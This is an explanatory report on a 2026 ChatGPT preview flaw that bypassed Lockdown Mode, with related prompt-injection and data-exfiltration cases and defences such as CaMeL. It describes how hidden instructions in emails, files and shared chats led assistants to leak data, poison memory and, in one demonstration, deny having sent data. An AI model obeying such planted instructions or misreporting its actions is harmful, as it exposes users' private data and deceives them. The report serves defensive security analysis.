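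Both figures are upper bounds. The first is right only if the preview already existed on 13 February. If OpenAI added it on the last day of that month, the maximum for an organisation falls to 202 days. The second applies only to a user who was among the first to receive the setting in a gradual rollout and turned it on at once. Both also depend on OpenAI having already set the faulty permissions when each period began. Nobody has published that date, so the flaw may have existed for a much shorter time.

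People who never used Lockdown Mode may have been exposed for longer, because the flaw did not depend on the setting. If the preview arrived on 1 February, they were exposed for at most 229 days.

The risk was probably higher in the summer than in the spring. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that in late May the company withdrew Canvas from its GPT-5.5 models and moved its writing and coding functions into writing blocks and code blocks. People who had been building small web pages in Canvas then had a reason to use the preview instead, which would have given an attacker more potential victims.

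A user's exposure also depended on what they opened. If the accountant from the earlier example previewed one of her own tax forms before the repair and never used a stranger's GPT or shared chat, her risk was very small, regardless of the number of days.

### Did anyone use it?

Duggan and Antipov both say that Check Point's researchers reported no real attacks using the flaw. Duggan's company, which collects data on cyberattacks, has no evidence of any either. Still, Duggan says nobody knows whether attackers exploited the flaw before it was fixed, and that seems right.

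Check Point was poorly placed to know whether anyone had been harmed, because its researchers found the flaw while analysing Lockdown Mode, not while investigating a theft. Any victims might not have noticed either. In the desktop demonstration, the user did not approve any transfer, and her conversation would have looked unchanged afterwards.

The usual records may not reveal an attack either. The popup ran on the user's device and could contact an attacker's server directly, so the transfer might not appear in OpenAI's network logs. A company that monitors its employees' connections might have recorded it, but would need to know which connection to look for. Security teams normally search old logs for addresses and files that a known attacker has used. Check Point published none, as Duggan points out, so companies have nothing to search for. This would be expected if only the researchers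 had ever used the technique.

OpenAI could probably investigate better than anyone else, because it stores custom GPTs and shared chats and could search them for pages that tried to open a popup in this way. Whether it did so is not public.

The lack of reports is better evidence about the attacks that deceive people, because those attacks can leave traces. A fake update leaves a malicious file on someone's computer, where antivirus software may find it. A stolen password leads to a sign-in from an unfamiliar place. On 25 September, a week after the repair, OpenAI introduced a security history page that lists sign-ins, sign-outs and changes to security settings. The page might help someone who typed their password into a fake login page, if the list goes back far enough, but it would not help someone whose conversation was copied, because copying involves no sign-in.

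Widespread abuse therefore seems unlikely, because a campaign against thousands of people would probably have produced some complaints about strange ChatGPT windows, or some infected computers. A few targeted thefts are much harder to rule out. OpenAI first designed Lockdown Mode for executives and security teams at prominent organisations, whom a patient attacker would target individually.

The attacker would also have had to discover the flaw before OpenAI fixed it. That is possible, since others besides Check Point were studying the preview. The Hacker News reports that Parameter Labs published a different flaw in the same component a week before Check Point's disclosure. Criminals could have been studying it too, though nothing published suggests that they were.

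### No CVE, bounty or public statement

Many software flaws receive a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Duggan found none for this flaw, and Check Point does not cite one. The lack of a known number is little indication of how serious the flaw was. The catalogue is most useful to customers who need to know which of their programs to update, and companies that repair their own online services often do not request a number. A security team that tracks flaws by CVE number could easily have missed this one.

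No bounty payment is publicly known either. OpenAI runs a programme that pays outside researchers for reporting some kinds of flaw, and the size of a payment would have suggested how serious the company thought the bypass was.

OpenAI does not appear to have made a public statement about the flaw. TechRadar's article quotes Check Point at length but includes no comment from OpenAI. OpenAI's release notes for 21 September to 30 October cover flashcards, credit scores and a $500 monthly plan, but not the flaw or its repair. The notes mostly announce new features, so the omission is not suspicious. But unless OpenAI told them privately, people who had turned on Lockdown Mode had to learn about the flaw from a security company and the press.

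### How reliable are the accounts?

Most of the coverage repeats Check Point's report, sometimes through several intermediaries, so ten such articles provide little more evidence than one. Schock (2026), in *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode soll umgehbar gewesen sein*, relies on an article from the news site Notebookcheck and acknowledges that he could not consult the original. Duggan read the whole report but did not test the technique or check the fix himself, and he warns readers that "Five percent of this is wrong somewhere."

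Check Point sells security products, and its recommendations suit that business. TechRadar reports that it urged organisations to get a clearer view of how their staff use AI and to control the exposure of sensitive data. After Check Point Research described an earlier ChatGPT leak in March, The Hacker News (2026) gave similar advice, concluding that organisations need their own security layer.

A commercial interest like this is more likely to affect the emphasis than the basic facts. It gives Check Point a reason to put "zero-click" near the top and the conditions further down, but much less reason to invent a flaw, since OpenAI could have denied it and Check Point's researchers need vendors and customers to believe them.

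Schock cautions that the account is not independently confirmed. That was fair given the evidence he had, but the fix partly confirms the central finding, because OpenAI would have had little reason to remove those two permissions unless they had existed and caused a problem.

News of the repair also comes from Check Point, because OpenAI made its statement to the researchers and not to the public. The main reason to believe it is that OpenAI could easily have contradicted it. Accounts published in the first two days after the disclosure report no denial, though OpenAI had little time to respond. Web developers can also easily check the claim by inspecting the preview to see whether the frame's permissions are gone, because a browser receives those permissions along with the page. None of the accounts mentions anyone outside the two companies having done so.

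Even a confirmed fix would support only the claim that popups could leave the sandbox. The evidence for how much of a conversation the researchers copied, and for how convincing their fake windows were, would still be Check Point's own report and videos.

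## Was this an isolated flaw?

This was not an isolated flaw. On 28 October 2026, eight days before Check Point's disclosure, the security company Parameter Labs published a separate, more serious flaw in the same HTML preview. Since the start of 2025, researchers have also got data out of ChatGPT through its code-execution environment, deep research, connected apps and a Google Sheets add-on, and out of Microsoft 365 Copilot through a single email.

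Lockdown Mode would have helped against some of these attacks but probably not others. It disables or limits the main features involved in two of the five other ChatGPT cases. The features involved in the remaining three are not on OpenAI's published list.

### A more serious flaw in the same preview

Parameter's researchers found that a shared chat could run their code in the ChatGPT session of any signed-in user who opened it. Once a user has signed in, ChatGPT's website treats requests from her browser as hers, so code running in her session can do almost anything she can do there. Goyal (2026) reports in *Do the Math* that the researchers' code listed the victim's conversations, opened one she had never shared, and sent data from it to an outside server.

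If the accountant from the earlier example had opened such a link, the stranger could have read her chats about every client. With the popup flaw, he would probably have seen only the conversation she was having at the time.

As intended, the preview's sandbox stopped a page inside it from reading the main ChatGPT page. But browsers let a framed page send messages to the page around it, and many websites rely on this. The shared chat also contained an interactive graph, and the software that drew it accepted such messages without checking who had sent them. A page in the preview could use this to place its own content in the main ChatGPT page, outside the sandbox. ChatGPT also limited which outside sites could supply scripts, but the researchers got around that limit through one of the allowed sites.

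Goyal writes that the graph and the preview "looked harmless on their own". An engineer who tested either feature separately could easily have concluded that it was safe.

Parameter reported the flaw through OpenAI's bug bounty programme on 18 October. OpenAI confirmed it and raised its severity from P2 to P1, the company's most serious category, according to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026). OpenAI partly fixed the flaw on 22 and 23 October, according to Cornelißen's *ChatGPT: Geteilter Chat las fremde Konten aus* (2026), and had repaired both versions of its website by 26 October. Parameter tested the theft only between separate accounts and reported no real attacks.

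OpenAI paid the researchers $5,000, which Willison called "a bit cheap for a vulnerability this serious". OpenAI had itself rated the flaw in its top category, which supports his view. The attack gave access to nearly everything in an account.

Parameter found the route on 13 October, 25 days after OpenAI repaired the popup flaw. The repair did not affect the new attack, which did not need a popup.

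### Was opening the link enough?

One version of the attack only required the user to open the link, but another also required a click on the preview. Goyal's summary includes only the first, which may be why accounts of the flaw differ.

In the most reliable version, the victim opened the shared chat and clicked ChatGPT's ordinary Preview button once. The researchers later found that they could mark the page so that ChatGPT opened the preview automatically. They repeated this three times in a separate account, and each time a harmless alert appeared after about four and a half seconds, showing that their code was running.

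In both versions, the victim had to be signed in for the attacker to reach her private chats. She also had to open a link, so neither version was zero-click, unlike the ChatGPT Classic demonstration. Opening the link was a small obstacle, because it led to ChatGPT's real website and a user who checked the address would have found nothing wrong.

### How the two flaws compare

Both flaws got past the preview's sandbox, but in different directions.

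| | Popup flaw | Account takeover |
|---|---|---|
| What it crossed | From the sandbox into a new, unrestricted window | From the sandbox into the main ChatGPT page |
| What it exposed | Chat messages, and anything the victim gave to a fake window | Private chats and most of what the victim's account could reach |
| What the victim did | Desktop: talk to a malicious custom GPT. Browser: click in the preview | Open a shared chat while signed in and, in one version, click Preview |
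| Was Lockdown Mode at issue? | Yes, Check Point bypassed it | Not directly, because the target was the signed-in account |
| When OpenAI fixed it | 18 September 2026 | 26 October 2026 |

The second flaw exposed more because of its direction. Code in the main page had the victim's identity, so it could request conversations from ChatGPT's servers that were not on the screen.

The popup flaw was worse in one respect, because it defeated a setting people had turned on to prevent data theft. The takeover flaw put more people at risk, since it could affect any signed-in user who opened a malicious link.

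### A hidden exit from the code-execution environment

ChatGPT can write and run programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet the user has uploaded. They run in an environment that OpenAI designed to have no direct internet access. In March 2026, Check Point Research reported that data could still get out. OpenAI had blocked ordinary requests to outside sites, but the system computers use to look up website addresses still worked, and the researchers could hide data in its traffic.

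No approval dialog appeared because ChatGPT did not classify these lookups as data leaving the conversation. Nothing prompted the model to refuse either, since it operated as if the environment could not send anything out.

The attack could start with a malicious prompt or a custom GPT. Check Point Research suggests that an attacker could advertise the prompt as a productivity tip or a trick for unlocking paid features, so that a block of strange text would not look out of place.

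To demonstrate the leak, the researchers built a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results with the patient's name on them and described symptoms. The researchers' server received the name and the GPT's medical assessment. When the user asked whether ChatGPT had sent the data anywhere, it said it had not.

An attacker could therefore take only the conclusions drawn from the documents, which Check Point points out are often more sensitive. In the accountant example, one sentence saying that her client cannot pay his tax bill could be more useful to a stranger than forty pages of receipts. The channel also worked in both directions, so the researchers could send commands into the environment and get the results back.

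OpenAI told the researchers that it had already identified the underlying problem internally. It completed the fix on 20 February 2026, and Check Point reports no indication that anyone had exploited the flaw. OpenAI evidently finds some of these problems in its own testing, but this leak still worked when outsiders tried it.

### Three attacks that began with an email

The next three attacks relied on prompt injection by email. All three became public before OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode.

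**EchoLeak** was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. The startup Aim Security found it in January 2025. An attacker could send an employee an ordinary-looking email that contained hidden instructions. If Copilot later read the email while answering a work question, the instructions made it put confidential information into the address of an image. The employee's app then requested the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

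*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past Microsoft's filter for malicious instructions, its rule that removed outside links, and its list of approved sites. The list failed because the request went through one of Microsoft's own services, which was on it.

Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that the data at risk included emails, spreadsheets and chats. Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 and discovered further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the final repair to May, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that the time Microsoft took was "on the (very) high side", partly because the right teams first had to learn about a new kind of flaw. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers.

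Microsoft also gave EchoLeak a CVE number, although customers had nothing to install, so OpenAI could have requested one for the popup flaw too. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists EchoLeak's severity as 9.3, or critical, in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

**ShadowLeak** affected ChatGPT's deep research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The restructuring email that OpenAI later used as an example came from this attack. In Radware's test, the attack took an employee's name and address from the inbox. Radware's *ShadowLeak* warns that the same approach could work with other connected services, such as file storage and calendars, and expose contracts or customer records.

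EchoLeak sent data out through an app on the employee's device, but ShadowLeak sent it directly from OpenAI's servers. The transfer never crossed the network of the victim's employer, so the employer could not have seen it. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), a shorter advisory on the same flaw, concludes that the organisation would have no forensic evidence to examine.

Radware reports a 100% success rate for its final version, while OpenAI gave 50% for the restructuring email. The two companies may have tested different versions, since the researchers revised the email repeatedly and found that small wording changes made a large difference.

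Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers and acknowledged it on 3 September.

**ZombieAgent** came next and got around OpenAI's response to attacks like ShadowLeak. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a link before opening it, so that attackers could not make it attach private data to the address. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the new attack got information out using only links that ChatGPT opened exactly as it had received them.

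The data at risk included mail and files in connected services such as Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub, plus the user's chat history and ChatGPT's memories. In one version, a file the user shared with ChatGPT planted instructions in its memory, and the attack then ran every time the user sent a message, even in a new chat. In another, the attacker collected email addresses from the victim's inbox and could send the same malicious email to each address. The researchers also altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave misleading medical advice, which is harmful even if no data leaks.

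Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, eight days after publishing ShadowLeak, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. The findings became public on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, reports that OpenAI restricted the agent from opening links found in emails, with some exceptions. That would fit with the check OpenAI described in 2026 for whether an address is already public.

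### An add-on for spreadsheets

In spring 2026, OpenAI released an add-on that puts ChatGPT in a sidebar in Google Sheets. Within a month it had more than 185,000 downloads, and the security company PromptArmor had found a way to steal spreadsheets through it.

PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* describes a test in which a user building a financial model imported a sheet of outside data that contained instructions in white text. When the user asked ChatGPT to help combine the data with the model, it ran an attacker-controlled script with the permissions the user had given the add-on. The script copied the financial model, found a link in it to another workbook, and continued until it had taken 12 workbooks.

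The script ran even though the user had turned on the add-on's setting that makes ChatGPT ask for approval before it edits a spreadsheet. The stop button did not stop a script that had already started. The scripts could also cover the sidebar with an imitation of ChatGPT or open a phishing window, much as Check Point later did with popups.

PromptArmor emailed OpenAI on 8 May and followed up twice. It received only an automated reply, so it published its findings on 27 May. A member of OpenAI's security team then acknowledged that the report had been missed and said that the company had removed the model's ability to write this kind of script in the add-on.

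Other companies' spreadsheet assistants have had similar problems. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* describes leaks from Anthropic's Claude for Excel and from a spreadsheet tool made by the finance company Ramp. With Claude, the user saw a request for approval, but it hid the outside address where the data would go. Anthropic improved the request after the disclosure, and Ramp fixed its flaw on 16 March 2026.

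### Would Lockdown Mode have covered these features?

The question is partly hypothetical. OpenAI had fixed ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent before it announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026. The code-execution flaw existed alongside Lockdown Mode for only a week. The Google Sheets flaw became public when Lockdown Mode was available to organisations but not to most personal users. Only the account takeover came after the wider rollout had begun.

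In the table, "documented" means the researchers named a feature that also appears on OpenAI's current list. "Inferred" means the answer depends on reasoning about what the list covers.

| ChatGPT case | Was a listed feature involved? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | Yes. Lockdown Mode disables deep research | Documented |
| ZombieAgent | Yes. Lockdown Mode limits browsing to cached pages and restricts many connected apps | Documented for the features, inferred for links in emails |
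| Code-execution flaw | Probably not. The list restricts file downloads for data analysis but not the environment itself | Inferred |
| Google Sheets flaw | Probably not. The list does not name the add-on | Inferred |
| Account takeover | Probably not. The list does not name the preview, and sharing is unchanged | Inferred |

ZombieAgent required the attacker's server to receive a live request each time ChatGPT opened a link. Cached browsing should prevent those requests, even in a managed workspace where an administrator has left the email app on. But Lockdown Mode does not change memory, so instructions or a false medical history planted there could still affect ChatGPT's answers.

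The list suggests that Lockdown Mode would not have blocked the code-execution flaw. ChatGPT can still work on uploaded files in Lockdown Mode, which suggests that the code-execution environment stays available, and the doctor GPT needed only an uploaded file and a conversation. OpenAI may restrict the environment further in Lockdown Mode without saying so, but nothing on the list indicates that it does.

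The Google Sheets add-on is harder to classify because Lockdown Mode limits some actions that apps take within ChatGPT, whereas here ChatGPT was working inside another company's product. OpenAI says the setting covers "many tools and capabilities in OpenAI products", which could include the add-on, but a restriction on ChatGPT's own browsing would not obviously stop a script that ran with the user's Google permissions.

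In the account takeover, the attacker's code ran as part of ChatGPT's website in the victim's browser. Willison writes that the code could send data out through an image. Lockdown Mode restricts images in ChatGPT's responses, but this image would have come from the attacker's code.

### What the cases share, and where they differ

In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) describes what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. He wrote that researchers had already found similar attacks "in a dozen different products". All the cases here have some version of these three elements. In each case, the user was doing something the product is meant for, such as summarising email, opening a shared chat or importing data.

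Data usually got out through something the designers had a good reason to allow. Copilot trusted a Microsoft service, the code-execution environment needed to look up addresses, and the graph software accepted messages so that its parts could work together.

The language model's role varies more. EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and the spreadsheet attack all required the model to follow a stranger's instructions in the victim's session, and a model that reliably refused would have stopped them. In the account takeover, the attacker prepared the whole chat in advance, so the victim's ChatGPT did not have to follow any instructions. Once she opened the chat, the attack depended on ordinary web software. The popup flaw also depended on ordinary web software at the point where the data left.

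This difference may help explain how long the repairs took. OpenAI fixed the account takeover in eight days. It needed about seven weeks for ShadowLeak and 81 days for ZombieAgent, and Microsoft needed about four months for EchoLeak. An engineer can make software reject messages from the wrong sender and then check that it does. An assistant that has to read email is harder to restrict without making it useless, and ZombieAgent showed that a first fix may not be enough. But these are only four cases, and OpenAI may have fixed the takeover faster because it rated the flaw P1.

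The amount of data at risk depended mainly on what the assistant or the session could reach. The code-execution flaw exposed one conversation and its files. The email attacks exposed whole mailboxes, and the spreadsheet attack spread from one workbook to others. Connecting ChatGPT to more services makes it more useful to the accountant, but it also increases the amount of data one successful attack can take.

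No published account reports a real victim. As with the popup flaw, this is weak evidence that there were none, especially for attacks such as ShadowLeak that leave no trace on the victim's network. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but they mean that it worked on a product in commercial use, not that criminals had used it.

These cases show that such flaws recur, but not how common they are. Security companies found all of them, and most of those companies, like Check Point, have a commercial reason to publicise dramatic examples. Researchers also concentrate on popular products, so the fact that ChatGPT appears here five times and Copilot once does not show that ChatGPT is less secure than its competitors.

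## Can blocking outbound connections stop data theft?

Blocking outbound connections can stop data theft even after an attacker has fooled the model, but only on the routes the block covers. Lockdown Mode closes many routes, but it did not cover the popup. Other designs leave the connections open and limit what a stranger's text can make the assistant do with them. These designs have done well in tests, but they make the assistant less useful, sometimes much less.

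### Why block the exit?

The case for Lockdown Mode starts from the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) says the danger comes from combining the three, so removing any one of them prevents data theft, even if the model obeys the attacker.

The accountant from the earlier example can't easily give up two of the three. ChatGPT needs her client's figures to help with a tax return, and it has to read a stranger's report to summarise it. It can do both without a live connection, though she may have to look up this year's tax rates herself.

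Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, applies this reasoning to Lockdown Mode. He calls the ability to send data out "by far the easiest leg to restrict" without making the system far less useful. He writes that the setting "looks really good to me", but has reservations about what it implies for everyone who leaves it off.

He also quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, who called Lockdown Mode "an excellent tool" for people whose position, work or data puts them at higher risk. Stuckey acknowledged that users lose some functions when they turn it on and said it was not meant for everyone. He was recommending his own company's product, but the claim is modest and matches what OpenAI says elsewhere.

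The approach has also worked before. Willison's 2025 article lists more than a dozen AI products that researchers had shown could leak data, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of these leaks promptly, usually by closing the route the data had taken. Lockdown Mode closes many routes at once, before anyone has reported a leak through them.

### A filter compared with a block

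A company can also try to stop the attack earlier, with a filter that detects malicious text before the model reads it. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and considers that rate a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep trying, so even a filter that rarely fails is likely to miss an attack eventually.

Suppose a filter catches 99% of malicious messages, and an attacker sends 500. If each message has the same 1% chance of getting through, whatever happened to the others, the chance that the filter stops all of them is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

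1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%.

The table gives the same calculation for other filters and other numbers of attempts.

| Attempts | Filter catches 95% | Filter catches 99% | Filter catches 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | 99.3% | 39.4% |

A message that gets past the filter leads to data theft only if the model follows the message's instructions and the data then leaves the system. The filter can't prevent either step.

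With a hard block, the number of attempts doesn't matter. The 500th attempt on a blocked route fails just as the first one did. But the block does nothing on routes it misses, so even a first attempt there may succeed.

The 99.3% figure holds only if the attempts are independent, and real attempts seldom are. If the attacker sends 500 copies of one email, a filter that always gives the same result for the same text will catch all of them or none, so the chance that at least one gets through stays at about 1%. An attacker who changes the wording after each failure may do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to work than earlier ones.

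In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this kind of learning helps. Their software revised malicious text over six rounds, based only on which versions had succeeded. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, the PIGuard filter stopped every attack from a fixed set, but 28.0% of the revised attacks succeeded. With another filter, ProtectAI, the success rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%.

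Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to overcome the model's own resistance. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 from tests in which the attacker adapted. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been higher, at about 38% and 99%. The difference is probably because some test scenarios were much harder to attack than others, so extra attempts at them achieved little.

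The 99.3% figure is therefore an illustration, not a forecast for any real filter. But the Claude figures support the general point, since the success rate was about 13 times as high with a hundred attempts as with one.

### Every route has to be covered

The main objection to a block is that it must cover every route by which data could leave, including routes through features the company adds later. Willison wrote in 2025 that the ways a tool could send out data are "almost limitless". His view that the exit is the easiest part to restrict can still be right, because a known feature is easy to switch off even if it is hard to find every feature that needs switching off.

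*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) named this difficulty. It describes a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner.

Some of the routes he lists are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the program's owner can read. Others are easy to overlook. The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, so the program could encode a little information in the amount charged. It could also alternate between heavy and light work, and another program on the same computer could read the message from the changes in speed. Lampson calls this last kind a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended to carry information.

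He concluded that a trustworthy system must list every channel and then block each one, and that there is probably no rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. Still, he thought the number of channels was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and argued that designers could block them or at least limit how much each could carry.

The March 2026 leak from ChatGPT's code-execution environment resembles the example of the bill. The system had to look up website addresses for ordinary reasons, and researchers hid data in the lookups.

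One of Lampson's rules fits the popup flaw even better: if a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the second program must be confined too. ChatGPT confined the page in the HTML preview, but the page could open an unconfined window. OpenAI fixed this in the simplest way that satisfies the rule, by preventing the page from opening windows.

Lampson also explains that leaks deserve special attention because they generally leave no sign, whereas a program that does its job badly leaves the customer with wrong results as evidence.

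In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every protected object. ChatGPT's popup check failed this standard because it covered only some of the frames in the preview.

Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, matters more for features added later. A system should list what it permits and refuse everything else. If the designers forget something, the system refuses a legitimate request, and someone soon complains. A system that lists only what it forbids will allow whatever its designers forgot, and nobody may notice, because ordinary users have no reason to try improper routes. This may be why the popup gap lasted until security researchers looked for it.

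OpenAI describes Lockdown Mode in the riskier of these two ways, as a list of features that it disables or limits. The underlying software may work differently and refuse connections by default. But if new features are unrestricted until OpenAI adds them to the list, every launch could create another way for data to leave.

OpenAI's February announcement describes a better rule, under which Lockdown Mode disables some features entirely when the company "can't provide strong deterministic guarantees of data safety". If OpenAI applied it to every feature that can reach the internet, the rule would be close to a fail-safe default, and the HTML preview would have stayed off unless it met that standard.

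In early December 2026, a month after Check Point's disclosure, OpenAI's list still did not mention HTML previews, so users couldn't tell from it whether Lockdown Mode added its own restrictions to them. The omission doesn't mean that previews are unsafe, because the September repair changed the preview's sandbox for everyone.

### Does one gap defeat the setting?

Check Point's Eli Smadja told The Hacker News that the flaw shows a company's AI controls can be no stronger than the application around them. The popup supports his conclusion, since it got around the listed restrictions without breaking any of them.

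A gap on one route does not cancel the protection on the others, especially once the company has repaired the gap. Suppose ten attackers target the accountant while she has Lockdown Mode on. Nine rely on methods that the setting blocks, such as a malicious image address or an email aimed at deep research, and one knows about the popup. The setting stops nine of them, so having it on is still better than having it off.

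But Smadja's conclusion is closer to the truth for someone singled out by a capable attacker, who will look for a method the setting doesn't block and needs to find only one. The setting is therefore least certain to protect the prominent targets it was first meant for, although they may still be better off with it.

Fixing a block also tends to last longer than fixing a filter. Once OpenAI had removed the popup permissions, no rewording of a malicious prompt could restore them. That route stays closed unless OpenAI reopens it by mistake or someone finds a flaw in the browser. Developers can improve a filter after each successful attack, but the next attacker may only need to rephrase the prompt.

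Blocking outbound connections can't prove that no gaps remain. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that security is a negative requirement, since the designer has to show that nobody can misuse the information in any way. They warn that designers who concentrate on individual mechanisms, especially unbeatable ones, can come to trust the whole system too much. Similarly, the word "deterministic" accurately describes how Lockdown Mode limits browsing, but a customer could easily take it as a promise about ChatGPT as a whole.

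### Limiting what a stranger's text can influence

Another approach lets the assistant send data but prevents untrusted text from controlling what is sent or where. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

Suppose the accountant asks an assistant to summarise the stranger's report and email the summary to her client. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the design, CaMeL divides such a job into three parts:

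1. A planning model, which sees her request but not the report, writes a short program: open the report, summarise it, and send the summary to the client.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the report and writes the summary.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks the security rules before each action.

The hidden instructions reach only the second model, which can't send anything. They might make that model write a bad summary, but they can't add a step that emails the income figures to the stranger. The security rules can also limit who may receive private data, in case an attacker misuses a step already in the plan.

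Lockdown Mode would prevent many actions of this kind. CaMeL lets the assistant send the email, which some work requires. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains why a sandbox alone is not enough for such work. If the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the assistant send sensitive data in a plausible-looking message. A check on where the data came from might catch this.

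### What the protection costs

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 35 attack goals and 97 ordinary tasks, such as managing email and paying bills. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and that no attack of the kind it was built to stop succeeded. CaMeL also processed about 2.8 times as much text, which makes it more expensive to run.

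The loss of usefulness was larger in other tests. Ma and colleagues compared ten defences on five models and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but on four of the models it also reduced usefulness more than any other defence. Rewording an attack does not help much against CaMeL, because the software tracks where data came from, not how it is worded. This protection depends on CaMeL's security rules being correct.

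Usefulness suffers because the planning model must choose what to do before the outside data is read. This is fine when the accountant names the action and the recipient, but it works badly for a request like "do everything on my to-do list", where the list determines the actions. Such requests are also the most dangerous. Without a defence, 87.5% of the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded when the user left the choice of action to outside content, compared with at most 63.9% for more precise requests.

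In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) accept this limitation. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable safety guarantees while it depends on current kinds of language model, and ask instead which narrower agents could be both useful and safe. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to achieve this.

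| Pattern | How it limits untrusted text | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Little for the attacker, but the assistant can't use what it finds |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | An attacker can change the content of an email that the plan sends |
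| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can get itself wrongly classified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside data without tools | An attacker can corrupt the text that the second model produces |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before it reads outside data, as in CaMeL | An attacker can change content that passes through the program |
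| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The prompt can still influence the step before its removal |

The map-reduce pattern would suit an accountancy firm that wants to collect this month's invoices from a folder and email them to a colleague. A separate model checks each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can pass as an invoice, but it can't make the assistant send other files to a stranger.

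Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten kinds of assistant, from a customer service chatbot to a software engineer. They reason about each design but do not measure attack rates, so their paper is better evidence of how widely the patterns apply than of how well any one product would resist attack.

### Successors in 2026

Several 2026 papers extend CaMeL to settings the original design did not fit. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts it to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write a plan in advance for everything the agent might encounter. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo.

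The adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still trick the agent into taking the wrong branch of a legitimate plan, which the researchers call branch steering. In one test, an advertisement looked like a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because its plan included a step for closing such notices.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a formal way to state the order in which events must happen, so that software can check a plan before running it.

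Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Their demonstration used three agents, all running CaMeL. A coordinating agent obtained job applicants' details from a database agent and passed a summary to a messaging agent. Someone had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents treated it as data, but the messaging agent received it as part of a request from the coordinating agent and emailed the details to an outsider.

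This is another complete mediation problem, because each agent was secure by itself but the attack got through where one handed work to another. The researchers addressed this by making agents pass instructions and outside data separately. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the new system.

On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the new system lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points. If that trend continues, this kind of protection will reduce success rates less as models improve.

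GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the test without CaMeL, and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. Most of the successful attacks were on two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But these results may not mean that CaMeL is becoming less necessary. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, and that larger tests with adaptive attackers have found weaknesses in every leading model.

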